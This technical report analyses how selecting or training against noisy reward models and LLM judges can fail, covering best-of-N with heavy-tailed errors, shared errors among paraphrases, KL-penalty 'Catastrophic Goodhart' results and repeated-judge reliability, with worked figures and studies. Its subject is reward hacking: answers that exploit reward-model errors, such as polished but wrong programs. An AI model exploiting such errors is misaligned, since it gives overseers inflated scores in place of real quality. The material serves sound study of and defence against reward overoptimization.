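Suppose every point has a true reward with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and every reading has independent noise of variance 1. One isolated point has a reading of 3.0. Elsewhere, five neighbouring points have readings that average 2.0, and the selector treats their true rewards as equal.

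The isolated point has a posterior mean of 3.0 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5. Averaging the five readings cuts their noise variance to 1/5, so the group's posterior mean is 2.0 × 1/(1 + 1/5) = 1.67. The selector should choose a point from the group, although the isolated point has a 42% chance of being better. If the group's readings averaged less than 1.8, the selector should choose the isolated point instead.

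This result depends largely on the assumption that neighbours are equally good. Suppose instead that all five measurements are exactly 2.0 and that the points' true rewards have pairwise correlation r. Each point then has a posterior mean of 2.0 × (1 + 4r)/(2 + 4r), which is 1.62 if r is 0.8, 1.5 if r is 0.5, and 1.0 if r is 0. The group therefore beats the isolated point only if r exceeds 0.5.

Users usually estimate this correlation from the readings, by choosing the covariance parameters that make the readings most probable. Frazier warns that this can produce unreasonable values, such as ones that make the curve vary too quickly, and describes adding a prior on the parameters to prevent it. If the estimated correlation is too low, the selector makes too little use of neighbouring readings, and if it is too high, the selector smooths away real but narrow peaks.

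### When neighbours share the error

An article on Goodhart's Curse warns that maximizing a learned estimate U of the true value V will seek out places where U − V is high. Malov ends his post by asking what this could mean if U is unbiased. U − V then averages zero everywhere, and if it is random, it isn't high in any particular place.

A commenter replies that the learning process runs only once, producing one function U that an AI system then maximizes. U − V is therefore a fixed function with its own high and low regions. Malov restates the point by saying that U is random in the sense that training could have produced many different functions, which average to V at every x.

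In this report's notation, V is the true reward R, U is the score S, and U − V is the fixed error B. Veronica's noise was all trial noise, whereas a trained reward model has only fixed error. Its errors might average to zero across many hypothetical training runs, but the selector has only one run's result.

A fixed error can be harmless to the neighbour argument if it varies independently between answers, but the argument fails when neighbouring answers share the error. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour confident prose, and five paraphrases of the same confident answer all score highly. The paraphrases may be equally good, but each score could include the same undeserved bonus for confidence.

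In the earlier example with the isolated reading of 3.0 and the group of five, suppose all five points have equal true rewards and their readings average 2.0. Each reading still has a total error variance of 1, but the five readings in the group now share part of their error.

| Share of error variance common to the group | Error variance of the group's average | Group's posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
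| None | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| One sixth | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| Half | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If more than a sixth of the error variance is shared across the group, the isolated point, at 1.5, becomes the better choice. If all of it is shared, five readings together are no more accurate than one.

The posterior mean formula can handle correlated errors, because V may include covariances as well as variances. Garnett allows any such matrix and notes that strongly correlated readings reduce the effective number of measurements. But the selector has to know the covariances, and Frazier reports that almost all work on Bayesian optimization assumes independent noise of constant variance. A selector who applied that assumption to a reward model would mistake agreement caused by a shared error for evidence of quality.

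The wrong assumption can reverse the meaning of the evidence. Suppose five neighbouring answers score 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the prior mean is 0, and reward and error each have a variance of 1. If the answers are equally good and their errors are independent, the 3 is mostly luck, and every answer has a posterior mean of 0.5. If their true rewards are independent and all five share one error, that error is probably small because four of the scores are 0, and the first answer has a posterior mean of 2.5.

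In an intermediate case, the fixed error varies along the curve in the same way as the true reward, so its covariances are a constant multiple of the reward's. With a prior mean of zero and no trial noise, the formula then multiplies every score by the same factor. Neighbouring scores have no influence, and the point with the highest score also has the highest estimated reward.

Scoring more answers with the same reward model can't show which of these cases applies. Even without trial noise, the scores show only how R + B varies between answers, and a smooth error looks like a smooth reward. Independent errors are easier to detect when the true reward is known to be smooth, because they make the scores of neighbouring answers vary erratically.

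To check whether neighbours share errors, the selector could collect careful human ratings for several groups of paraphrases and subtract those ratings from the reward model's scores. If the differences are similar within each group but vary between groups, the paraphrases share much of their error. The selector must also decide which answers count as neighbours, since texts, unlike the days of a month, have no natural order.

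## Picking the top-scored answer when reward-model errors have different tails

A best-of-N system usually treats its sampled answers as separate candidates. With a single reward model, all of the error in their scores is fixed, so each score S is the true reward R plus a fixed error B. Whether the top-scored answer is still good depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

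### Why a large N tests only the highest scores

Imagine ranking every answer that a language model might give to a prompt by its score, and let u be the fraction of answers that score lower than a given one. Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at position u. Such an answer outscores N − 1 random rivals with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N answers could be the winner, so the average true reward of best-of-N is

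V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

Gui and colleagues take this formula from earlier work, including *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The factor N u^(N−1) is the weight that best-of-N gives to each position. All positions have equal weight when N = 1, and the weight shifts towards the highest scores as N grows.

Suppose 50% of the answers scoring below the 90th percentile are right, and 90% of those between the 90th and 99th, but only 20% of those above the 99th. Best-of-N then returns a right answer 72% of the time with N = 16, 57% with N = 64 and 25% with N = 256.

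An extra answer changes the outcome only if it outscores all the others. Its value therefore depends mainly on how Q changes near position N/(N + 1), the 99th percentile when N = 99. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't have more peaks and troughs than Q has. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can stop at the first N where one more answer no longer helps.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that V(N) has at most one peak or trough for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this is too strong. If the top 1 in 100,000 answers in the example above are always right, the success rate still peaks near N = 20 and falls to about 21% at N = 1,000, but then it climbs towards 100%, so it has both a peak and a trough.

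### What an extreme score reveals

Gui and colleagues ask when Q falls at the top, assuming that the true reward is bounded and independent of the error. In the simplest case, an answer is either right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0) with equal probability, and the reward model adds an error of unit scale. A score of 20 means either a right answer with an error of 19 or a wrong answer with an error of 20. The chance that the answer is right depends on how much rarer an error of 20 is than an error of 19.

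If errors are normally distributed, an error of 20 is about 300 million times rarer than one of 19, so the answer is almost certainly right. Under a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|B|), each extra unit makes a positive error 2.72 times rarer, so the odds that the answer is right are 2.72 to 1 at every score above 1. Under Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, an error of 20 is only 1.23 times rarer than one of 19.

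| Score | Chance of a right answer, normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 20 | nearly 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

When the reward model's errors follow a Student's t distribution, a selector choosing among answers that score 2, 5 and 20 should take the one that scores 2. An answer's chance of being right peaks at 0.76, at a score of about 2.3, and an answer that scores 20 is about as likely to be right as one that scores 0.7.

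Averaging these chances over the winning scores gives the success rate of best-of-N:

| N | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 84% | 73% | 72% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 58% |

For Student's t error, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11, whether the scale of the error is 1 or 3. The best N falls to 5 with 1 degree of freedom, where the tail is heavier, and rises to 22 to 24 with 5 degrees of freedom. The best N therefore depends largely on the tail, while the scale of the error mainly affects the height of the peak at that N.

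A selector that knew the error distribution could do better than always choosing the highest score, whatever the value of N. With a thousand answers, at least one score would almost certainly be close to 2.3, and choosing that answer would be right 76% of the time, compared with 58% for always choosing the highest score.

The pattern holds for every bounded true reward. As N grows, the expected true reward of the best-of-N answer approaches the highest possible value under normal errors, though very slowly. Under Laplace errors, it levels off between the average reward and the highest. Under heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the prior mean, which is what choosing at random would give.

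Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed that normal noise never reverses the order of equally noisy candidates. Gui and colleagues find that an error distribution has this property for every prior exactly when the logarithm of its density is concave. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition, but heavy-tailed errors do not. For any error distribution that fails it, there is some mix of good and bad answers in which a higher score means a lower expected reward.

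### When bad answers have the noisiest scores

Picking the top-scored answer is safe under normal errors in this analysis because the errors have the same spread for every answer. If the error instead had a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, an answer that scored 2 would have a 0.67 chance of being right, but the chance would fall to 0.45 at a score of 3 and 0.015 at a score of 5. Scoring 5 would take an error of 4 standard deviations for a right answer but only 2.5 for a wrong one.

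Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal and their spread depends on true reward, best-of-N converges, as N grows, on the level of true reward with the widest spread, provided there is a single such level. Best-of-N can therefore converge on the worst answers or the best, depending on which have the widest errors.

### Simulated reward models

Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of three priors, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each combination, they generated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and tracked the true reward of the highest-scoring candidate as the number of candidates, N, grew. They counted a decline only if the fall from the peak to N = 512 was statistically significant.

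With true rewards spread evenly over a bounded range, true reward declined in 24 of 54 combinations. These were all the combinations with Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. True reward did not decline in any combination with normal or Laplace errors. With Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the prior mean.

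A higher correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the loss at N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward.

Another 12 combinations used normal errors whose spread depended on true reward. When the best answers had the noisiest scores, all six curves were highest at N = 512. When the worst answers had the noisiest scores, four of the six curves declined, and in the largest decline best-of-N became worse than a random choice. In one of the declining combinations, the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

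These simulations confirm the theory for errors that meet its assumptions. They can't show which kind of error a real reward model makes.

### Real reward models

For a more realistic test, Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems. Four open reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it, which made 16 conditions across the two problem sets.

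Correctness declined significantly in only one condition, when Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the question. It peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). In this condition, the top 1% of answers by score were correct 3.1 points less often than the average answer. When the model saw the question, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

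The missing question may not explain this failure, because removing it also changed the format by putting the answer in place of the user's message. When the researchers kept the usual format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the fall was only 0.8 points and not significant. Length doesn't seem to explain the failure either, because the top-scored answers in the failing condition were shorter than the rest.

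The broadest test used PPE, a public collection of 32 answers per prompt on five tasks, from four language models. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model. In six pairs, the four highest-scored answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

Correctness clearly rose and then fell in only one of these six pairs, the one with Eurus-RM-7B, where it peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 points at N = 32. In three others, selection significantly reduced correctness from the start. Compared with a random choice, best-of-32 lost 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

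Each of those three models put fewer than half of the pairs of right and wrong programs in the correct order, so their rankings were poor throughout, not only at the top. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be the main problem, and picking a program at random would work better than looking for the right N.

The highest-scored wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python and to describe what the function does. Whether picking the top-scored program helped also depended on which language model wrote the code. With Eurus as the reward model, the top-scored programs were 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them and 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did.

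Failures in PPE were rare and confined to one task. But PPE dates from 2024 and tests N only up to 32, so it is weak evidence about newer reward models or much larger searches.

### Using labelled answers to limit N

Gui and colleagues turned their formula into a procedure for limiting N. They split the PPE prompts into two halves and used the known correct answers in one half to check the four top-scored answers per prompt. If these were worse than average, they chose the N that worked best in that half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They measured the result on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

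Compared with always using N = 32, this cap raised correctness by 0.85 points on average across the 65 pairs and by 9.2 points across the six failing ones. A softer rule, which samples one of the 32 answers at random but favours those with higher ranks, gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the failing pairs.

Checking the top four answers in the ranking was not clearly better at predicting the need for a cap than measuring the model's accuracy on all pairs. The researchers compared cases where the cap had helped with cases where it had not, and counted how often each measure gave the higher risk to the case where it had helped. The top-four check did so 98% of the time, and accuracy on all pairs did so 97% of the time. The check has the advantage of showing which values of N are at risk.

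Khalaf and colleagues propose a related method, HedgeTune, which also needs a sample of answers with known true rewards. It converts scores to positions in the ranking, estimates how true reward varies with position, and finds the setting at which further optimization stops helping. The setting can be N or the strength λ in a rule that chooses each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 all answers are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-N.

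The first experiment used 60,000 answers to one prompt. The reward model's score was set to equal the true reward except among the top-scored answers, where higher scores meant lower true reward. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

The second experiment used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, whose scores served as the true reward. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell with N, and tuning N or λ recovered the peak. In others, the small model's scores disagreed with the larger one's throughout, and the best setting was λ = 0. Because the "true" reward was itself a learned score, the experiment couldn't detect errors that both models share.

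HedgeTune searches for a point where the slope of V(N) is zero. If V(N) has several peaks and troughs, that point may not be the highest. A developer who already has labelled answers can avoid this problem by estimating V(N) for every N up to the size of the pool and choosing the N with the highest estimate.

### Using only the shape of the scores

Labels are expensive, and for open-ended questions they may not exist. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose a method that uses only the scores. They rescale the scores from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the highest ones cluster near 1. When many answers score near 1, they call the distribution heavy-tailed. The term here describes the scores, not the errors it has described so far.

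The method takes the K highest scores and computes

κ = average of ln[(1 − next score below the K) / (1 − score)]

For example, if the three highest scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and K = 2, then κ is the average of ln(0.4/0.1) and ln(0.4/0.2), or 1.04. If the scores are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45, κ is only 0.08. A high κ makes selection cautious. An answer's chance of being selected then rises roughly in proportion to its score, which is called inference-time pessimism. When κ is low, the chance rises almost exponentially with the score, as in the softer version of best-of-N.

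Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three language models and four reward models, using up to 1,024 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grew, best-of-N generally improved and then declined, while the fixed cautious rule stopped improving early. Their adaptive rule reached a higher peak than the cautious one and largely avoided the decline. They note that κ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers, and many practical uses of best-of-N draw fewer than that.

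The theory behind the method is less convincing. It compares upper bounds on the reward each rule could lose, but the rule with the lower bound may still lose more in practice. These bounds depend on the average size of the error but not on its tail.

The right choice can also differ between cases with the same κ. Many answers may score near the maximum because the prompt is easy and nearly all answers are good, or because the reward model overrates a common kind of bad answer.

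Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of how far the top scores spread out correctly predicted the need for a cap in only 36% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. This shows that the shape of the scores can be misleading, but it wasn't a test of Best-of-Tails, which they could not run because the PPE scores have no known maximum.

### Why a finite sample can't certify the tail

We can learn little about much larger values of N from even a large set of labelled answers. Suppose a reward model's errors are normal except on 1 answer in 100,000, where they are heavy-tailed. With N = 256, the chance that at least one sampled answer has a heavy-tailed error is 0.26%, so the success rate is within 0.26 percentage points of what it would be with only normal errors.

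As N grows without limit, the rare errors eventually produce nearly all of the highest scores, and the success rate falls back to that of a random choice. Making these errors rarer delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Gui and colleagues prove that the decline can come after any finite N, even if results have been good up to that point.

Testing more prompts helps only a little. The MATH-500 experiment had 500 × 256 = 128,000 answers, which would contain one or two of these rare errors on average. Estimating the tail further out requires assuming that it continues like the observed part, which the data can't confirm.

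A developer who always uses N = 16 can estimate how well it works without knowing the rest of the tail. Labelled pools of at least 16 answers per prompt are enough, if they come from the same kinds of prompts and the same language model. But performance at N = 16 isn't enough to infer that N = 1,000 would be better still.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers also use reward models to train language models, and this training can raise scores much more than best-of-N does. To limit this, they usually train the model to maximize its average score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the original model. This divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over the trained model's answers, where p is an answer's probability under the trained model and q is its probability under the original.

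Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some model has an average score above the target and a KL divergence from the original model below the limit. If true reward is light-tailed, such a model is hardly better than the original.

The construction leaves the original model almost unchanged but makes extremely high scores slightly more common. Suppose scores above t occur with probability 1/t³ in the original model and 1/t in the new one. The average score rises by about 1.5 whatever t is, while the KL divergence from the original model is 0.013 for t = 1,000 and only 0.00003 for t = 1,000,000.

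With an exponential tail, where scores above t have probability e^(−t), the same change would require a divergence of about 1 at either value of t. With a normal tail, the required divergence would grow with t. This is why Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at tails heavier than any exponential.

For t = 1,000, the model in the example multiplies the probability of extreme scores by a million. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N, so it can't make this change at ordinary values of N.

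The theorem shows only that such models exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that true reward may well rise along with the score. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make true reward arbitrarily high.

Error tails also matter when a selector accepts any answer that scores above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true reward of accepted answers returns to its average before selection as the threshold rises. It instead grows without limit when the errors have sufficiently light tails. Both results again assume independence.

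### Testing reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also gave Starling 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

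Since random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used an optimization program to search for inputs that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only 2.24, and Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama but would raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is far from the case the theorem describes, in which a small KL divergence allows a large increase in score.

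The results suggest, but don't prove, that these two models have light-tailed errors. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and 16,000 samples can't rule out an error that occurs once in 100,000. The researchers measured scores rather than errors, so large errors could in principle go unnoticed if they cancelled large differences in true reward, though the researchers consider this unlikely.

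### When errors depend on true reward

Light tails are reassuring only if the error is independent of true reward, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. They cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowered true reward. That shouldn't happen if the errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the features that earn undeserved points may also make the answers worse, although they can't rule out heavy tails in those reward models.

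The reward model Starling may be another example. Its scores for Llama's texts looked light-tailed, yet in PPE it was among the reward models that chose worse programs than random selection would. The simpler explanation is that it systematically overrates certain wrong programs, though its errors on code may instead have a different tail.

Requiring the error to average zero at every level of true reward isn't enough either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to an answer from the middle range, because only those answers have any error. They state that expected true reward falls to 0 as the score grows. The correct limit is 1, which is still finite, because normal errors favour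 the best answers within the range. If the errors were normal and independent of true reward, expected true reward would grow without limit.

Labelled answers avoid the need to assume independence. When answers are simply right or wrong, Gui and colleagues show that the chance of a right answer at a given score depends only on how common right answers are and on the ratio

Λ = (density of that score among right answers) / (density of that score among wrong answers)

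The score is evidence for the answer if Λ is above 1 and evidence against it if Λ is below 1, whatever the relationship between error and true reward. Where there are enough labelled answers, a selector can use them to estimate Λ and choose the answer with the highest Λ instead of the highest score. At the very highest scores there are too few labelled answers, so the selector must again rely on assumptions.

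### When true reward has the heavier tail

High scores can be trustworthy even when the error is heavy-tailed, because true reward may have a heavy tail as well. If true reward and error are independent and have the same distribution around zero, each is expected to contribute equally to the score. The expected true reward is then exactly half the score, however heavy the tails, so the answer with the highest score is still the best choice.

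If true reward has a much heavier tail than the error, an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme true reward, and the score needs almost no correction. Financial returns are a plausible example, since a few investments earn far more than the rest. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting a stock-trading system's reward to a fixed range to guard against extreme errors would remove its incentive to pursue large gains or avoid large losses.

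Many uses of best-of-N lack this protection because their true reward is bounded. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and a grade out of 10 can't exceed 10, so any heavy tail in the scores must come from the error.

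## Scoring the same answers repeatedly with one judge

A reward model that doesn't sample gives an answer the same score every time, so rerunning it adds no information. A judge that samples its text can grade the same answer differently on each run, and the spread of those grades shows how much a single grade depends on chance.

### What two scores per answer reveal

Estimating how much of the spread between answers is noise requires at least two scores per answer. If the two scores of an answer are S₁ = R + B + e₁ and S₂ = R + B + e₂, their difference is e₁ − e₂, because R and B cancel. When the two errors are independent and have the same variance, the variance of this difference is twice the variance of either error.

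Suppose a judge grades three answers twice and gives 6 and 8, 7 and 7, and 9 and 8. The squared differences are 4, 0 and 1, which average 1.67, and half of that average, 0.83, is the estimated variance of the trial noise. Three answers give a rough estimate, but the selector can make it as precise as they like by having the judge grade more answers. The covariance between the first and second scores likewise estimates the variance of R + B.

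Neither estimate assumes normal errors, but both need independent trials. If a provider stores the judge's first reply and returns it again, or if the judge can see its earlier grade, the two errors will be positively correlated and the estimated noise will be too small.

### Kotlarski's lemma

The variance doesn't show whether the noise has heavy tails or is skewed. The differences between scores can't show the direction of the skew, because the difference between two scores of the same answer is e₁ − e₂, which has a symmetric distribution even when e does not. A judge that occasionally scores an answer five points too low produces the same distribution of differences as one that occasionally scores it five points too high.

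The two scores taken together do contain this information. Kotlarski's lemma, published in 1967, recovers the whole distribution of the noise from pairs of scores. Franguridi and Moon (2025), in *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models*, state its conditions for two measurements of a common quantity M, which here is R + B:

- M, e₁ and e₂ are jointly independent.
- The error e₁ averages zero.
- The characteristic functions of M, e₁ and e₂ are never zero.

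The characteristic function of a variable X is φ_X(t), the average of exp(itX), and it determines the distribution of X completely. Under independence, the joint characteristic function of the two scores splits into three factors:

φ(s, t) = φ_M(s + t) · φ_e₁(s) · φ_e₂(t)

Taking the logarithm, differentiating with respect to s, and setting s = 0 leaves the slope of ln φ_M at t. The e₂ factor drops out because it doesn't contain s, and the e₁ factor contributes only the average of e₁, which is zero. Integrating the slope from 0 gives ln φ_M, and therefore φ_M. Dividing the characteristic function of a single score by φ_M then gives the characteristic function of the noise.

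The zero-average condition is a convention. If a judge adds half a point on every trial, the scores are the same whether we count that half point as part of e or as part of B. The lemma therefore identifies the noise only up to an additive constant, which the convention assigns to B.

The condition on characteristic functions is needed because the method divides by them. An error of +1 or −1 with equal probability violates it because its characteristic function, cos t, is zero at t = π/2. Some bounded errors satisfy the condition. For example, an error of +0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 otherwise has a characteristic function whose absolute value never falls below 0.4. Franguridi and Moon's statement that the condition excludes every bounded distribution and every discrete one with finitely many values is therefore too strong.

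Evdokimov and White weakened the condition in 2012 to allow zeros, as long as the characteristic function of e₁ and its derivative are never zero at the same point and the zeros of e₂'s characteristic function are isolated. The error of +1 or −1 meets this weaker condition. *Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity* (2018) avoids the problem by drawing conclusions about the distribution of M from the underlying equation without solving it.

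Independence is harder to satisfy with an AI judge. On a scale that ends at 10, a judge whose average grade for an answer is 9.5 can't grade it three points above that average, so the noise depends on the average grade, R + B. Some questions also produce more variable grades than others. A selector who can run many trials doesn't need the lemma, because fifty grades of one answer show that answer's noise distribution directly.

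The method also needs grades that were not selected for being high or low. If a log keeps only the highest and lowest of five grades, the errors in those two grades depend on each other. *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (2026) explains that the joint characteristic function then no longer factors, so recovering the distributions requires a different argument and further assumptions.

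### Why R and B stay together

Repeated scoring can't separate true reward from the judge's fixed error, because every score includes the two only as a sum. Kotlarski's lemma recovers the distribution of that sum, but not how much of it is reward and how much is error.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limit for judges that compare two answers at a time. Verdicts alone can't reveal how much a judge favours elaborate answers for their elaboration and how much for their quality, because different splits between the two give every verdict the same probability. Developers therefore can't remove the preference for elaboration, as they often try to, by adding a term for it to the statistical model and estimating its size from the verdicts. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every assumed size of the preference fitted equally well to four decimal places,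 and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Showing the same pair of answers in both orders can reveal a judge's preference for the answer shown first. Xu and colleagues test for a preference for elaboration in a similar way, by giving the judge two versions of the same answer, one terse and one with added phrases that contain no information. If the two versions are equally good, any consistent difference in how the judge treats them is error. With this design, some sizes of the preference for elaboration fit the data better than others, by 172.7 units of log-likelihood. The design reveals only the part of B that comes from elaboration, and only if the added phrases are worthless.

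### Reliability and accuracy

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two independent sets of scores for the same candidates. It measures consistency, so it does not separate fixed error from quality.

Suppose R, B and e are independent and normal, with variances 1, 0.5 and 2. Averaging T trials leaves R and B unchanged and divides the noise variance by T. R then accounts for 1/(1.5 + 2/T) of the variance in the averaged score, while the test-retest reliability is 1.5/(1.5 + 2/T). The last column shows the average true reward of the answer with the highest averaged score among 16. Perfect scores would give 1.77.

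| Trials per answer | Share of variance due to R | Test-retest reliability | True reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.42 |
| No limit | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

Scoring each answer eight times raises the winner's reward from 0.94 to 1.33, which is most of the gain repetition can provide. Further repetition can raise reliability from 0.86 to 1, but it can add only 0.11 to the winner's reward.

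The share due to R is also the correct shrinkage factor. A selector who has measured the trial noise and assumes that everything else is quality would use the reliability instead. With eight trials, the winner's mean score is 2.34 in expectation. The selector would expect a true reward of 2.00, but the true reward would average 1.33. Grading the winner again wouldn't expose the mistake, because the new grades would also average 2.00. In this example, the selector overestimates the winner's reward by 50% regardless of the number of trials.

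The selector also can't tell from the repeated scores when R's share is low. If R had a variance of 0.1 and B a variance of 1.4, the reliability column would be identical, but R's share would never exceed 0.07.

Lowering the judge's temperature to zero can make this harder to see. The judge then returns nearly the same grade each time, so any error in it repeats too. The measured noise falls, but the grade may be no closer to the truth than a single grade sampled at a higher temperature.

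### Fifty trials per question

Yagubyan also had the same two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, grade each answer to the 29 questions 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation, which here estimates the test-retest reliability of a single grade, was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. If trials are independent, averaging eight grades would raise these figures to about 0.92 and 0.96.

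Across both judges, 44.7% of the variance in grades lay within questions, where the same judge gave the same answer different grades. Yagubyan attributes the other 55.3% to differences in quality, but this portion is the variance of R + B, so it also includes any persistent error, such as a judge's bias toward a certain style.

It also includes differences between questions, which don't help a selector choose between two answers to the same question. The average gap between the two answers' mean grades was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while a single grade had a standard deviation of about 0.60 around its mean. A gap of 0.36 therefore reaches twice its standard error after about 22 trials per answer, and a gap of 0.19 after about 80. Most practical choices are between less closely matched answers and should need fewer trials.

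For verdicts on pairs, Yagubyan calculated how often a smaller number of trials gives the same verdict as the majority of all 50 trials. One trial did so 86.6% of the time. On average it took 3 trials to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%, but for the 15 least stable questions it took 15 trials to reach 90%. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the majority incorrect, but nobody checked the majority against an independent standard. The figures therefore measure how many trials it takes to reproduce the judge's majority verdict, not how often that verdict is right.

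### Choosing among 128 solutions

Using problems with known answers also lets researchers measure correctness. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, write 128 solutions to each of several hundred mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. Each model then judged its own solutions repeatedly, and the researchers checked whether the top-rated solution was correct.

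They introduced a method called SCORPIO, which scores solutions in small random groups:

1. Shuffle the 128 solutions and divide them into 32 groups of four.
2. Show the judge one group at a time and have it rate all four solutions together.
3. Shuffle again, form new groups, and repeat for the chosen number of rounds.
4. Average each solution's ratings over all rounds.
5. Return the solution with the highest average.

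On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the strongest competing method's, and it matched that method's best accuracy at 17% to 41% lower cost. On programming problems, all the methods reached similar accuracy, but SCORPIO was 18% cheaper with GPT-OSS-20B.

One mathematics problem, which asks for the smallest product of three positive numbers, shows how grouping helps. The right answer is 1/576, but GPT-OSS-20B gave 576 in 67 of its 128 solutions because it assumed without justification that each number was greater than 1. The model rated one of these wrong solutions 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when it scored the solution alone, but 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 trials when it scored the solution in random groups of four, apparently because a different answer in the group led it to check the assumption.

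Rating the answer alone more times would only have confirmed the score of 10. Rating answers in groups changed the evaluation, which changed the fixed error. But larger groups were not always better. On programming problems, groups of eight produced more persistent ranking errors than smaller groups, perhaps because the judge had more to compare at once.

Even with SCORPIO, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below that of perfect selection, which would succeed whenever at least one of the 128 solutions was correct. This average covers the two models and three kinds of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, also fell short when choosing among eight attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, levelling off about 9 points below perfect selection.

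### What "bias" means in a ranking error

To explain the shortfall, Buvanesh and colleagues looked at every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution. Let p be the probability that the complete scoring procedure, including all its averaging, rates the incorrect solution at least as high as the correct one. They split this probability into two terms:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

They call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. If p is 0.5, both are 0.25. If p is 0.9, the procedure is consistently wrong, with a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09.

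Both of these terms depend on p, which depends on how many trials the selector averages, so they don't correspond to the fixed error B and the trial noise e. Suppose two pairs have normal trial noise. In pair X, the correct solution has the higher long-run average rating, but noise reverses the order in 30% of single trials. In pair Y, fixed error puts the incorrect solution ahead by the same margin.

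| Trials averaged | Pair X: p | p² | p(1 − p) | Pair Y: p | p² | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

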